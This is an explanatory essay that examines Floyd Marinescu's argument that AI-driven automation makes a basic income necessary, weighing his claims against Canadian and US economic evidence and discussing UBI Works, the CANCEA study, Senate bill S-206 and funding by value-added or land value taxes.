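# Floyd Marinescu's argument that AI-driven automation makes universal basic income necessary

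## Who is Floyd Marinescu, and what does he campaign for?

Floyd Marinescu is a Canadian entrepreneur in software media and the founder of UBI Works, a non-profit that campaigns for a basic income in Canada. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement or income test. Its supporters have argued that it relieves poverty, increases personal freedom and simplifies welfare. Marinescu makes all of these arguments. He also draws on his own industry to argue that computing, and now AI, weakens the pay and bargaining power of most workers, so people need an income that does not depend on a job.

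### A career in software news

Marinescu began a computer science degree at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, in 1997. The university's profile of him, *Unlocking human potential through a universal basic income* (2024), describes his career from there. On a work term in Silicon Valley, he met the head of a start-up that trained programmers in the Java language, and he became its first employee. He helped build TheServerSide.com, a news site for Java programmers. Soon after the company was sold in 2002, he left to launch his own firm, C4Media, which runs InfoQ, a news site with articles by and for software engineers, and QCon, a conference series held in cities such as London, San Francisco and Beijing.

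He credits that move to a private version of the policy he now promotes. On Software Engineering Daily (2019), a podcast for programmers, Marinescu said that he had used money from stock options to invest in a rental property, and that the rent eased his financial fears enough for him to quit his job. "I basically gave myself a basic income," he said. He reckoned that without it he would have saved for another couple of years and launched during the 2008 financial crisis. The story illustrates how outside income can make a person bolder, though a programmer with stock options had more to fall back on than most people.

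Marinescu's work bears on his argument because his company, C4Media, exists to speed up the spread of new software. InfoQ's editors track how widely each tool or practice has been adopted and concentrate on those in the early stages, so that programmers in large companies can see what to take up next. Marinescu does not want to slow this down. He told the podcast that he wants more technology, with a counterweight that shares out the prosperity. He was less settled on what programmers owe to the people whose work they make cheaper. He said developers "should feel responsible" for the great decoupling, the gap that opened in the 1970s between growth in output per hour and growth in typical pay. A few minutes later he said they should feel "not responsible", but that they could be part of the solution and would otherwise be part of the problem. The second version fits his remedy better, since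 he asks developers to support a public policy, not to write different software.

In the same conversation, Marinescu also supported a basic income on grounds of freedom, saying he loved the argument that people without options are not free. He described the automation argument as the one Andrew Yang, then a candidate for US president, was using to frighten voters, but he defended Yang's statistics and said the great decoupling had moved both of them. Evidence against the automation argument would therefore weaken only part of his case for a basic income.

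### What the different kinds of basic income pay

The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines a UBI as universal, unconditional, individual, regular and in cash. A guaranteed basic income instead goes only to people with low incomes. It tops up their incomes to a set floor and shrinks as their other income rises. The usual formula is the negative income tax, in which the government sets a floor and a reduction rate, and pays each person the floor minus that rate times their earnings, until the payment reaches zero.

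With a floor of $24,000 a year and a rate of 50%, a single person who earns $18,000 receives $24,000 − $9,000 = $15,000, for a total of $33,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $48,000. These amounts (in Canadian dollars, like all those below) come from *Potential Economic Impacts and Reach of Basic Income Programs in Canada* (2020), a study by the research firm Canadian Centre for Economic Analysis (CANCEA). The table applies them to three single adults who have no other government benefits, and compares the results with a full UBI of the same size and the mixed plan that UBI Works proposed in 2020.

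| Yearly payment, before tax | No income | Earns $18,000 | Earns $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Guaranteed basic income (negative income tax) | $24,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| UBI Works' mixed plan | $24,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |

Taxes can make the full UBI equivalent to the guaranteed income, even though it looks far more generous. Suppose the government pays everyone $24,000 and also takes half of the first $48,000 that each person earns. The person on $18,000 pays $9,000 in tax and is $15,000 ahead. The person on $60,000 pays $24,000 and is no better off, just as under the guaranteed income. *Basic Income Explained*, an essay by Marinescu and Ken Yang (2026), argues without the arithmetic that a universal payment is in effect income-tested if the tax system recovers it from higher earners. Some practical differences remain. CANCEA notes that income-tested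 schemes carry stigma, cost more to administer and usually miss some of the people they are meant for, but pay out less money in total.

UBI Works has backed more than one of these designs. In 2018 it first backed Ontario's pilot scheme, a negative income tax with a floor of $16,989 a year for a single person and $24,027 for a couple. The Tamarack Institute's *The Latest* (2020) records that it launched "Recovery UBI", the mixed plan in the table, in August 2020. Every adult would receive $500 a month regardless of income, and a top-up would bring the minimum to $2,000 a month for a single adult and $3,000 for a couple. The top-up would fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings and by a full dollar for each dollar of most other government benefits. For a single person earning less than $36,000 a year, the plan would work exactly like the guaranteed income, and above that the person would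 receive only the $500 a month.

So although the plan had "UBI" in its name, three quarters of its floor depended on income. Yang and Marinescu concede that many people who say UBI mean a guaranteed basic income, and they now support both an income-tested floor against poverty and a universal dividend from shared resources.

### From the CEOs' letter to a national campaign

On 18 October 2018, the group CEOs for Basic Income published an open letter to Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, whose government was closing the province's basic income pilot about a year into its planned three years. Marinescu wrote the letter with Paul Vallée, head of the company Pythian. According to the group's press release, CNW's *Canadian CEOs Bring Case for Basic Income to Queen's Park* (2018), it had more than 100 signers with combined revenues of $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $14 million each. The local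 news site insauga, in *These Business Owners Want Doug Ford to Keep the Basic Income Pilot*, put their combined revenues at $2.1 billion and reported that most of the firms were small or midsize and only a third were in technology. By 2024, the University of Waterloo counted more than 170 signers.

In the passage quoted in IT World Canada's *Ontario tech CEOs ask Doug Ford to reinstate basic income pilot*, the signers complained that the share of low-income jobs was rising even though Canadian unemployment was at its lowest since 1976. They did not predict mass unemployment. Ontario went ahead with closing the pilot.

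The University of Waterloo dates the launch of UBI Works to 2019, but in a press release of 29 August that year the organisation described the CEOs' letter of October 2018 as its first project (UBI Works, 2019). The release announced a new initiative to make the economic case for a UBI in Canada. In it, Marinescu called basic income "the missing plumbing" that could make changes in the global economy benefit most people. Much of the organisation's work since then has been online petitions that email politicians. The University of Waterloo credits these with more than 800,000 emails since 2019. Probably a good deal fewer people signed, because one signature can send emails to several officials. For example, UBI Works' petition on AI and incomes goes to the signer's member of Parliament, provincial representatives and senators. In August 2020 the organisation said it represented over 40,000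 advocates.

### The study that UBI Works paid for

According to the University of Waterloo, UBI Works also funded a study, which CANCEA published in December 2020. HuffPost Canada reported that UBI Works had commissioned the study and designed one of the two schemes in it. CANCEA states that it alone decided on the method and contents, and that it accepts no funding that requires a predetermined result.

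CANCEA simulated the Canadian economy with a model of more than 38 million individuals, plus businesses and governments that hire, tax, spend and borrow. It tested a guaranteed minimum income for people aged 18 to 64, which followed Ontario's design but had a higher floor of $24,000, and Recovery UBI, which also covered people over 64. It varied whether households, businesses or government debt funded each scheme, and simulated the results over 25 years.

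Both schemes would lift about 3.2 million families above the poverty line, paying out $122 billion and $235 billion respectively in the first year. If households covered the whole cost, the economy would be 1.6% larger after five years under the guaranteed income than without it, and 1.8% larger under Recovery UBI. After 25 years, the gains would be 2.8% and 4%. Other ways of paying would do worse in the long run. If debt covered half the cost of Recovery UBI at first and businesses paid a tenth of the rest, the economy would end up 0.9% smaller than with no scheme.

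The growth comes mainly from spending. Poorer families spend more of each dollar than richer ones, so a transfer from rich to poor raises sales, and firms hire to keep up. This works only if firms produce more instead of raising prices. CANCEA assumed that 95% of the extra demand would turn into extra goods, within the 90% to 100% range it took from Bank of Canada research. That is a demanding assumption at this scale, because the scenario with the most new jobs adds roughly as many jobs as there were unemployed Canadians in 2019.

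Supporters have described the results too generously. The University of Waterloo writes that the research showed a basic income "would grow the economy by more than it costs". In CANCEA's figures, if households pay for the program, the guaranteed income's extra output in a given year exceeds that year's cost only after 18 years. Recovery UBI's extra output has reached only 85% of its yearly cost after 25 years. Over those 25 years, Recovery UBI adds about $2 trillion of output in total, while payments would total nearly $5.9 trillion even if they stayed at the first-year rate. HuffPost Canada compared up to $109 billion of new government revenue with the plan's yearly cost, but the $109 billion is a five-year total. CANCEA estimates the extra revenue at no more than $23 billion a year by the fifth year, about a tenth of the yearly cost.

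A country could still reasonably want a basic income that never pays for itself, because a transfer moves money between families and does not use it up. CANCEA expressly declined to argue for a basic income on grounds of growth. Its study does not test Marinescu's claim about automation, because it assumed that industries would keep developing as they had in recent years and did not model a wave of job-displacing technology.

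### Party votes and a Senate bill

The campaign's most visible success came at the conventions of the Liberal Party, which governed Canada throughout this period. The Liberal Party of Canada's *Results* (2021) ranks two basic income resolutions second and fifth among the 26 that members approved that April. The argument for the second-ranked resolution is similar to Marinescu's. Its sponsors wrote that AI and automation would make work more precarious, and that a UBI would give workers "leverage to say no to exploitative wages". The argument for the fifth-ranked resolution is based on poverty, the gaps that COVID-19 exposed and the success of emergency payments, and does not mention automation.

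Global News, in *Liberals approve pharmacare, basic income and long-term care standards during convention* (2021), reported a vote of 491 to 85 for a resolution that the party's parliamentary caucus had co-sponsored. The co-sponsorship matches the fifth-ranked text, so the vote is weak evidence that delegates accepted the argument from AI. The University of Waterloo says delegates drew on research UBI Works had promoted, though neither printed resolution names UBI Works or CANCEA. Delegates also voted down an inheritance tax on assets above $2 million, which would have helped pay for the convention's plans. Convention resolutions do not bind a government, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had already signalled that he was unenthusiastic.

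Members returned to the idea two years later. The Liberal Party of Canada's *2023 Open Policy Process* (2023) lists "Installing Guaranteed Liveable Basic Income" seventh among 24 official policies. The policy's title no longer included the word "universal".

A first basic income bill, S-233, entered Canada's Senate in December 2021 and reached the finance committee in 2023, as Narcity reported, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Senator Kim Pate introduced its successor, S-206, on 28 May 2025. According to the Parliament of Canada's page on the *National Framework for a Guaranteed Livable Basic Income Act* (2025), the bill passed second reading on 6 November 2025 and went to a Senate committee the same day. As of July 2026, the page showed no committee activity since then. The bill still needs a committee report and a third reading before it can go to the House of Commons.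 If passed, it would require the finance minister to develop a framework through which everyone over 17 could have access to a guaranteed livable basic income, according to the summary in the Senate of Canada's *Bill S-206* (2025), but it would not itself pay anyone.

### UBI Works and Common Wealth Canada

After founding UBI Works, Marinescu started a second organisation, Common Wealth Canada, whose website now hosts UBI Works' petition on AI and incomes. Common Wealth Canada says that members of its core team previously launched UBI Works. The petition, *AI is melting incomes. UBI is your leverage*, has no named author and includes a request that politicians contact UBI Works about next steps.

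The newer group, Common Wealth Canada, grew out of a distinction between two ideas of basic income that Marinescu had come to think important. In *Basic Income alleviates poverty*, a letter to supporters, Marinescu (2023) wrote that he had "founded and funded" UBI Works to win a guaranteed basic income for people in poverty. He contrasted that aim with an older idea of basic income as a property right, each person's share of wealth that everyone helped to create. Common Wealth Canada pursues this second idea through dividends and a land value tax, and estimates that the revenue could pay every adult about $7,500 a year. That is less than a third of the $24,000 floor in Recovery UBI, so the dividend could supplement a guaranteed income but not replace it.

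Marinescu argues that computing, and now AI, lets businesses produce more while relying less on most workers, whose pay and bargaining power weaken even where jobs remain. He says the gains go mainly to a small group at the top, although the technology builds on the work of earlier generations and on public investment. He concludes that everyone should receive an income that does not depend on a job, so that people can refuse bad work and share in what the machines produce.

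## How does he say automation lowers pay even when jobs remain?

In his 2019 talk *Basic income and the new golden age of capitalism*, given more than three years before ChatGPT was released, Marinescu argued that technology had created the middle class and was now destroying it. He spoke at TEDxWindsor, an independently organised event in Ontario, almost certainly on 8 June. The WEtech Alliance lists that year's event, *TEDx Windsor 2019; The Systems of Everything*, on that date, and he told Software Engineering Daily in December that the video would soon be out. In that podcast interview, where the transcript labels him "KR", he made the same argument in more detail to a host who doubted much of it.

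In the talk, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, Marinescu says that in the decades after the Second World War, a business that wanted to sell more had to hire more people. Competition for workers raised pay, and workers spent the money at those same businesses. He told the podcast that wages grew by almost 3% a year, in step with productivity (output per hour of work).

Marinescu says that link broke in the 1970s. Companies had begun to use mainframe computers and factory robots, and personal computers soon followed. The machines took over repetitive tasks, which make up much of most people's work. He says businesses then expanded without hiring as many new people as they once would have, so there was less upward pressure on pay. He does not claim that they fired workers in large numbers.

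Technology also exposed workers to foreign competition. Email and shipment tracking let companies spread production across continents, and online marketplaces later let them do the same with office work. Marinescu said in the talk that even a small business could hire a virtual assistant in the Philippines for four dollars an hour. Half of his staff worked in developing countries because he could afford more people that way. Unions had helped raise wages, but they lost their leverage against the combination of machines and foreign workers.

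He calls this technological displacement, meaning the loss of a kind of work because machines, or distant workers reached through technology, do it more cheaply. A displaced worker cannot take the same skills to another employer, and usually ends up in lower-paid work or none. Marinescu accepted that automation and AI might create more jobs than they destroy, but he expected more of the new jobs to be low-paid than middle-income. He told the podcast that only 8% of the jobs on offer in the United States were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He therefore predicted a small well-paid group and a large low-paid one, and thought AI would speed this up.

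### The truck-driver example

Marinescu worried that self-driving trucks would lower drivers' pay even if the number of trucking jobs grew. Andrew Yang was warning voters at the time that the trucks would put drivers out of work, but Marinescu thought an Uber-funded study that predicted more trucking jobs was probably right. In his view, long-haul driving pays well because few people want to spend 14 hours at the wheel, and it is the easiest driving to automate because highways are simpler than city streets. Once trucks drive themselves between cities, freight becomes cheaper, companies ship more of it, and more goods need local delivery. But far more people are willing to drive locally, and the former long-haul drivers compete with them, so pay falls.

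Marinescu guessed that local drivers earned about half as much as long-haul drivers, and said he had not checked. The figures below are hypothetical and are based on a smaller difference.

| Hypothetical case | Jobs | Pay per job | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: long-haul | 100 | $80,000 | $8.0 million |
| Before: local | 100 | $50,000 | $5.0 million |
| After: local only | 230 | $45,000 | $10.35 million |

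Employment rises by 15%, from 200 jobs to 230, while total wages fall by 20%, from $13.0 million to $10.35 million. Average pay drops from $65,000 to $45,000. Most of the loss occurs because the better-paid jobs disappear. Even if local pay stayed at $50,000, total wages would fall to $11.5 million.

The further fall to $45,000 also assumes that at least 30 newcomers will work for less than local drivers used to earn, since there are now 230 jobs and only 200 experienced drivers. Marinescu expected less skilled people to be happy to take the work. If too few came forward, companies would have to raise pay. The example also leaves out every other industry, although he acknowledged that cheaper transport stimulates the whole economy.

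*Trends in the Labour Market and Their Implications for a Basic Income* (Green, 2020) cites a forecast that self-driving vehicles would raise US unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points over 30 years. This fits Marinescu's expectation that most jobs would remain, but the forecast does not estimate what those jobs would pay.

### The interviewer's objections

Marinescu said that new digital jobs, such as labeling data for AI systems, editing podcasts and managing social media accounts, paid badly. Anyone looking for them on the freelance marketplace Upwork had to compete with people in South America and eastern Europe who could charge far less. He was responding to the podcast's host, who suggested that the displacement of workers might last only a generation, because truck drivers would retire and younger people had grown up with computers and could do the digital work. Marinescu replied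 that displaced workers needed help in the meantime.

The host had hired podcast editors. He started with the cheapest and ended up paying more for someone reliable who spoke fluent English, so he thought American editors could justify charging more. Marinescu answered that beginners would have to work for low pay for some time before they could earn that rate, and would need an income to live on until then. The host suggested a loan, and Marinescu asked who would lend to someone with no money.

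Neither man had figures on the size of this market. Green reports that about 0.5% of respondents in a US survey had recently sold goods or services through online platforms, and that Statistics Canada found the same percentage. About half of the Canadian providers rented out accommodation on Airbnb. So online work was too small then to have replaced many middle-class jobs, though these surveys do not count the foreign freelancers local businesses hired.

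The host also objected that self-driving trucks had not yet displaced any drivers, and called it dishonest to cite the number of drivers. Marinescu replied that automation had displaced four million US factory workers in the 2000s, that half of them never worked again, and that half of those went on disability insurance. This is evidence that displacement can do lasting harm, but not that trucking will follow the same course. The host, who supported a basic income himself, thought the case for it didn't depend on such a forecast. He argued that if one recipient in a hundred used the money to make a major discovery, that would pay for the other ninety-nine.

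### Did computers cause the great decoupling?

Marinescu told the podcast that wages had stopped growing around the time mainframes became common, and took this to mean that people had become less valuable in production. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, measured how far pay and productivity had diverged. The table gives the yearly growth rates of both, after inflation. Pay includes benefits, and median pay is the pay of the worker in the middle of the range.

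| Yearly growth | Productivity | Average pay | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1961–1976 | 2.8% | 2.9% | no data |
| Canada, 1976–1997 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Canada, 1997–2019 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| US, 1961–1976 | 2.3% | 2.2% | no data |
| US, 1976–1997 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| US, 1997–2019 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The gap is real, and Marinescu was nearly right about the first two decades. Median pay, adjusted for consumer prices, did not grow in the United States from 1976 to 1997 and fell slightly in Canada. After 1997 it grew by 0.7% a year in both countries.

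The table also shows that productivity growth roughly halved in the United States after 1976 and fell by even more in Canada, which is a problem for his explanation. If computers had let businesses produce much more with fewer people, output per hour should have grown faster. Pay grew more slowly partly because there was less growth to share.

Owners of capital received only part of the gap between productivity and pay. Uguccioni (2016), in *Explaining the Gap between Productivity and Median Wage Growth in Canada, 1976-2014*, found that median hourly earnings grew by 0.09% a year while productivity grew by 1.12%. According to Greenspon and colleagues' account of that study, 51% of the gap is explained by a widening difference between average and median earnings, as higher-paid workers pulled ahead of typical ones. A fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers,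 explains another 30%. The remaining 19% is explained by the prices of what workers buy rising faster than the prices of what they produce.

Greenspon and colleagues also tested whether productivity growth still helps typical workers. If pay barely rises as productivity grows, the gains may not be reaching workers, or they may be reaching workers while something else pushes pay down. Marinescu's theory is closer to the first explanation, because he thinks the technology that raises output also holds down pay.

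In the United States, the evidence suggests that productivity growth still raises median pay, while other forces hold it down. When productivity grew by one percentage point more, median pay grew by 0.5 to 0.7 points more, after the researchers adjusted for unemployment. They found no such link for median pay in Canada, but their estimates there were too uncertain to rule one out. Even in the United States, the test does not rule out that technology contributed to unequal pay. Computers could have steadily shifted demand towards highly skilled workers, widening pay gaps whether productivity grew quickly or slowly.

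The timing of Canada's productivity-wage gap is harder for Marinescu to explain. In *The Evolution of the Productivity-Median Wage Gap in Canada, 1976-2019*, Sharpe and Ashwell (2021) found that productivity growth outpaced median wage growth by 1.36 percentage points a year from 1976 to 2000, but by only 0.46 points from 2000 to 2019. The gap widened more slowly in the years when the internet, smartphones and online work spread. They argue that high unemployment, falling union membership and rising imports weakened workers' bargaining power before 2000, and that these trends then stabilised or reversed.

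In reply to the point about unions, Marinescu said that technology and globalisation had displaced them too, and that technology was "at the root of all of it". This claim is hard to test because it makes nearly every rival cause an effect of technology. It also does not explain why countries with similar computers had different results. The gap between average and median pay widened much more in the United States than in Canada, and Green notes that the labour share in the United Kingdom had risen over the previous two decades.

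Economic theory allows for the process Marinescu describes. Green discusses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with two kinds of innovation. Automation lets machines do existing tasks, which can directly reduce employment and wages. Other innovations create new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises demand for workers. The post-war boom that Marinescu calls a "coincidence" could be a period in which new tasks kept up with automation. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a force that can restore the balance. Businesses have the most reason to automate when labour is expensive, and as the returns to automation shrink, developing new tasks becomes more profitable. In this model, technology can lower typical pay, but it does not have to keep doing so.

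### Did automation cost six times as many jobs as trade?

Marinescu used this figure in both the talk and the interview without naming its source. It probably comes from Hicks and Devaraj's *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), a Ball State University report. Campbell's critical blog post, *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2017), quotes the report's estimate that productivity growth accounts for almost 88% of recent factory job losses. A commentary from the university's Center for Business and Economic Research, which Hicks directs, puts the share at 87% for 2000 to 2010. That leaves 13% for all other causes, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

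Estimates of this kind calculate how many people factories would have employed if productivity had not grown. Suppose that 100 workers once made 100 machines a year, and that 80 workers now make the same number. The method attributes all 20 lost jobs to productivity growth. But each worker now makes 1.25 machines, so the factory would have kept all 100 workers if it had sold 125. If imports took those 25 sales, then preventing either the imports or the productivity growth would have saved the jobs.

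Campbell objects to the choice of 2000 as the starting year. By the same method, factory employment would have grown by 60% between 1987 and 2000 if productivity had stayed the same. Yet factory employment was fairly stable in the 1990s, and productivity growth, if anything, slowed after 2000. Something else must have caused the sudden losses that followed.

Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found a deeper problem in the productivity figures. Government statisticians count a faster computer or chip as more output, even if the factory makes the same number of them. This makes the computer industry's output appear to soar, and the industry dominates the manufacturing total even though it produces only about 13% of manufacturing's value. From 1979 to 2000, manufacturing output grew 97% as fast as the output of the whole private sector. Without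 the computer industry, it grew only 45% as fast. Productivity in the rest of manufacturing grew about as fast as in the private sector, or only somewhat faster, so there was no sign of an exceptional wave of automation.

After reviewing the research, Houseman concluded that trade contributed significantly to the loss of 3.4 million US factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, and found little evidence that automation caused it. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blames trade deficits for 3.6 million lost jobs in the same period. That is slightly more than the net loss, so this estimate also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Hicks still blames efficiency in *Our efficiency killed factory employment*. The exact split is uncertain, but Houseman's work removes the main support for a ratio of six to one.

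Marinescu could give up the ratio and keep most of his argument, because he already counts work that moves abroad as technological displacement. His own example, the tool shops of Ontario's car-parts industry, combines foreign competition and automation. Chinese competition drove down prices in the 1990s, some shops closed, and the survivors automated to keep up.

A basic income would support people who lost their jobs to either automation or imports, but trade policy could prevent some of the losses caused by imports. The Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment* reports that Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, responding to Houseman's research, called for more vocational training and for the United States to keep the dollar from rising so far that it damages American factories.

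### The 35-cent projection

Marinescu told his Windsor audience that the top 1% could one day receive 35 cents of every dollar of income and the bottom half only 6. He got these numbers by extending the trends in the two groups' shares of US income since the 1970s by "a few decades". He said other Western countries were quite similar. In the interview, he first gave the bottom half's share as 6 cents, and later as 7 cents within 20 years.

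Projecting incomes along a straight line means assuming that whatever moved them in the past will continue at the same speed. That assumption would have failed in British Columbia. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Green's figures show the province's coefficient, before taxes and government benefits, rising from 0.35 in 1976 to 0.42 in 1996. A straight line through those two points would have reached about 0.50 by 2018, but inequality in the province began a gradual decline after 2002.

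The pattern was similar across Canada. Williams (2021) notes that the national Gini coefficient peaked in 1998 for income before taxes and benefits, and in 2004 for income after them. It covers the whole population, so it can fall even while the top 1%'s share of income grows. But the Canadian decline gives good reason to doubt that one country's trend applies throughout the West, or that it will continue for decades.

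Marinescu's other evidence of a shrinking middle class has a similar weakness. He showed maps of Toronto in which middle-income neighbourhoods had largely given way to low-income ones between 1970 and 2005. Most of that period came before Canadian inequality stopped rising. The maps would also change if rich and poor families moved apart, even if nobody's income changed.

### What British Columbia's expert panel learned

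The province's Expert Panel on Basic Income commissioned David Green, an economist at the University of British Columbia, to examine whether changes in the labour market justified a basic income. Green considered predictions that few jobs would remain, and also the view, closer to Marinescu's, that most jobs would become insecure and badly paid. He wrote his paper in December 2020, before generative AI became widespread.

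Green found that Canadian work became less secure in the 1980s and early 1990s, but that the trend then stopped. About 67% of men and 60% of women in work had full-time, permanent jobs, and these shares had hardly changed in 20 years. The labour share was about the same as in the late 1960s. Wage inequality had fallen since 1997 as pay near the bottom grew fastest, which Green credits largely to higher minimum wages.

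The kinds of work had also changed, but not in the way Marinescu expected. In British Columbia, routine occupations fell from 29% of jobs to 23% between 2003 and 2019, while the share of jobs that require more flexible decisions grew by the same amount. Green acknowledged that AI might later threaten these jobs too.

Some of his evidence does fit the idea that jobs can remain at lower pay. Green cites research on janitors and security guards whose employer changed from the company where they worked to a subcontractor. Their wages fell by about 10%, although they did the same work and no machine had replaced them. Green thought the most direct remedy was regulation making companies responsible for everyone who works on their premises.

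Green used economic models to judge what future technology might do. In the standard model, businesses can always build more machines, but a country cannot produce more workers at will. As machines multiply, businesses compete for people to work with them, so average pay eventually rises. Most workers could still lose if a minority gained enough to pull up the average. The benefits can also take a long time, as in England, where wages stagnated from 1800 to about 1840. The model also assumes that people remain relatively better than machines at some tasks. Green accepted that human work could end if machines could do everything better and far more cheaply.

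Green rejected the argument that a basic income was needed because paid work would stop distributing income. He thought it more useful to ask whether a basic income would help with the insecurity and inequality left over from the 1980s and 1990s, and he was unsure that it would. The payment might help people refuse bad jobs, but it might also let employers offer less security, and higher labour costs could encourage more automation. He suggested that a government could set up a small basic income as a precaution and expand it if the labour market became much worse, but he saw no reason to introduce a large one in advance.

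## Why does he want income separated from employment, and who would pay?

Green's evidence bears on only some of Marinescu's reasons for a basic income. Marinescu also holds that everyone has inherited a share in technology, that people need the means to refuse bad work, and that businesses need customers. He told Software Engineering Daily that he loved the freedom argument, whereas automation was Andrew Yang's argument.

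### Technology as an inheritance

In his Windsor talk, transcribed on VoiceTube, Marinescu argued that nobody builds a fortune alone. He said today's wealthy people, himself included, depended on an internet created with public money, on staff and customers whose schooling was publicly funded, and on the contributions of past scientists, philosophers and politicians. He concluded that at least some of the gains from technology belong to everyone. He calls a basic income a dividend, the payment an owner receives from an investment, and compares it to a public utility rather than a program for the poor.

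This argument doesn't depend on automation and would be just as strong in a country with full employment and rising wages. But it doesn't establish how large the dividend should be, or why it should be cash. A government could also share the gains through schools, hospitals and research, which is partly how earlier generations passed the inheritance on. Marinescu also proposes to pay the citizens of one country, although his description of technology as the inheritance of humanity, taken literally, gives a freelancer in the Philippines as good a claim as a Canadian.

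Marinescu suggested that jobs may have been a temporary way of sharing economic gains, a "coincidence of the past". While wages rose with output, most people received their share through work. He argues that if machines take over enough of that work, people will need another way to receive their share. Green found that Canada's labour share was about the same in 2020 as in the late 1960s, which counts against the idea that this had already happened there.

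Marinescu also cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work only 15 hours a week by 2030. Marinescu thought a basic income could bring this about even if most new jobs were badly paid, because people could live on the payment plus a part-time wage.

### The means to refuse, retrain and take risks

Marinescu believes people are free only if they can leave an unsafe home or workplace, or stand up to their government. A monthly payment gives them something to live on when they leave. It can also help those who stay, because an employer who knows workers could leave has a reason to treat them better. He told the podcast that if people received $1,000 a month, employers offering bad jobs would have to raise pay or improve conditions.

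He also hoped that people would accept the minimum wage for work they love, since the basic income would cover the rest of their needs. Pay would then tend to fall in attractive occupations and rise for unpleasant work. A basic income could therefore improve people's choices without raising average wages.

Marinescu argues that a basic income would give people time to retrain. A displaced worker without savings has to take whatever job is available, but a year's income would let them learn a new trade first. He makes a similar argument about starting a business. He distinguishes between an appetite for risk and a tolerance for it, since many people would like to try something new but few can afford to fail.

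These arguments would apply even without automation, since people had bad bosses and ideas for businesses before computers. Automation makes the arguments more urgent if it leaves fewer good jobs to move to or forces people to change occupations more often.

### Businesses need customers

Marinescu describes basic income as an economic stimulus, relying on the same spending effect as CANCEA's model. That effect does not depend on automation, unlike the stronger claim that the economy will run short of customers without such a payment. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that something else will have to give consumers their purchasing power if jobs no longer do.

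*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, models this loss of customers and finds that a basic income would not correct its cause. Suppose ten businesses sell to the same workers, and one can save $20,000 a year by replacing a worker with software. The worker then spends less, which costs the ten businesses $25,000 in profit, or $2,500 each. The business that automates gains $17,500, but the group loses $5,000. If all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $25,000.

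A basic income would bring a business the same extra sales whether or not it automated, so it would not change the business's decision. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem, while retraining and giving workers shares in their companies partly correct it. Marinescu wants more technology, so he may not mind that a basic income leaves the incentive to automate in place. But his claim that businesses need customers also supports a tax on automation, which he does not propose.

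### Why the choice of tax matters

A basic income meant to offset automation needs a source of money that automation won't eliminate. In a hypothetical country of three people with incomes of $0, $60,000 and $180,000, a 15% income tax raises $36,000, enough to pay each of them $12,000. After the tax and the payment, the first person gains $12,000, the second gains $3,000 and the third loses $15,000.

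Now suppose that software replaces the second person's job. The table shows what each person ends up with if the payment stays at $12,000.

| Illustration | Taxable income | Tax rate needed | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $240,000 | 15% | $12,000 | $63,000 | $165,000 |
| Job vanishes, and nobody in the country pays tax on the savings | $180,000 | 20% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $156,000 |
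| Job vanishes, and the lost wage becomes the third person's taxable profit | $240,000 | 15% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $216,000 |

The tax rate has to rise to 20% unless the lost wage becomes someone else's taxable profit. A tax on wages alone would miss that profit, so it would raise less money just as more people came to depend on the payment. However the government raises the money, the second person in the example loses a $60,000 wage and is left with only the $12,000 payment.

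### From Yang's sales tax to a land tax

In 2019, Marinescu supported Yang's plan to fund a basic income with a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers pay through higher prices. On the podcast, he called this "the market funding its own expansion", because recipients would spend the money at the businesses that collected the tax. Poorer people would pay the tax too, but most would receive more than they paid. At a rate of 10%, someone who spends $20,000 a year would pay about $2,000 in tax and receive $12,000 under Yang's plan.

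One advantage of a value-added tax in an automated economy is that a company can't avoid it by moving its profits abroad, because the government collects it where customers buy. But it taxes the owners' gains only when they spend them. If the third person in the example saved the extra $60,000, the tax would raise nothing from it.

By 2021, Marinescu had turned to economic rent, the income from owning something scarce beyond what is needed to bring it into use. For example, a new subway station raises the rent that nearby landowners can charge, although they did nothing to build it. *Smart Talk with Floyd Marinescu* (2021), from the Henry George School of Social Science, summarises his view that economic rent is humanity's technological inheritance and that collecting it is the fairest and most effective way to fund a basic income. The school is named after a nineteenth-century American economist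 who wanted to tax land.

When technology makes a city more productive, more people want to live and work there, so landowners can charge them more. A tax on land therefore collects some of the gains from technology, but not all of them, because a software company can earn large profits while occupying very little land.

In posts from August to November 2025, Marinescu (2025) promoted a land value tax, which taxes land but not the buildings on it. He thinks it is fairer to tax what people gain from owning land than what they earn from work. He also prefers it to a general wealth tax, because everyone needs land to live on, whereas other people's shares, gold or yachts don't raise anyone's cost of living. Without a land value tax, he argues, working people would always be trying to get ahead of the cost of living, even with a basic income. If everyone in a crowded city received another $1,000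 a month and nobody built more homes, tenants competing for housing could end up spending much of the money on higher rent.

Marinescu objects that an ordinary property tax charges the owner of a high-rise more than the owner of the vacant lot next to it. If each lot is worth $1 million and the high-rise adds $9 million to one of them, a 1% property tax costs the high-rise's owner $100,000 a year and the vacant lot's owner $10,000. A 5.5% tax on assessed land value alone raises the same $110,000 but charges each owner $55,000. The vacant lot's owner then has a good reason to build or sell, and the high-rise's owner no longer pays extra for having built.

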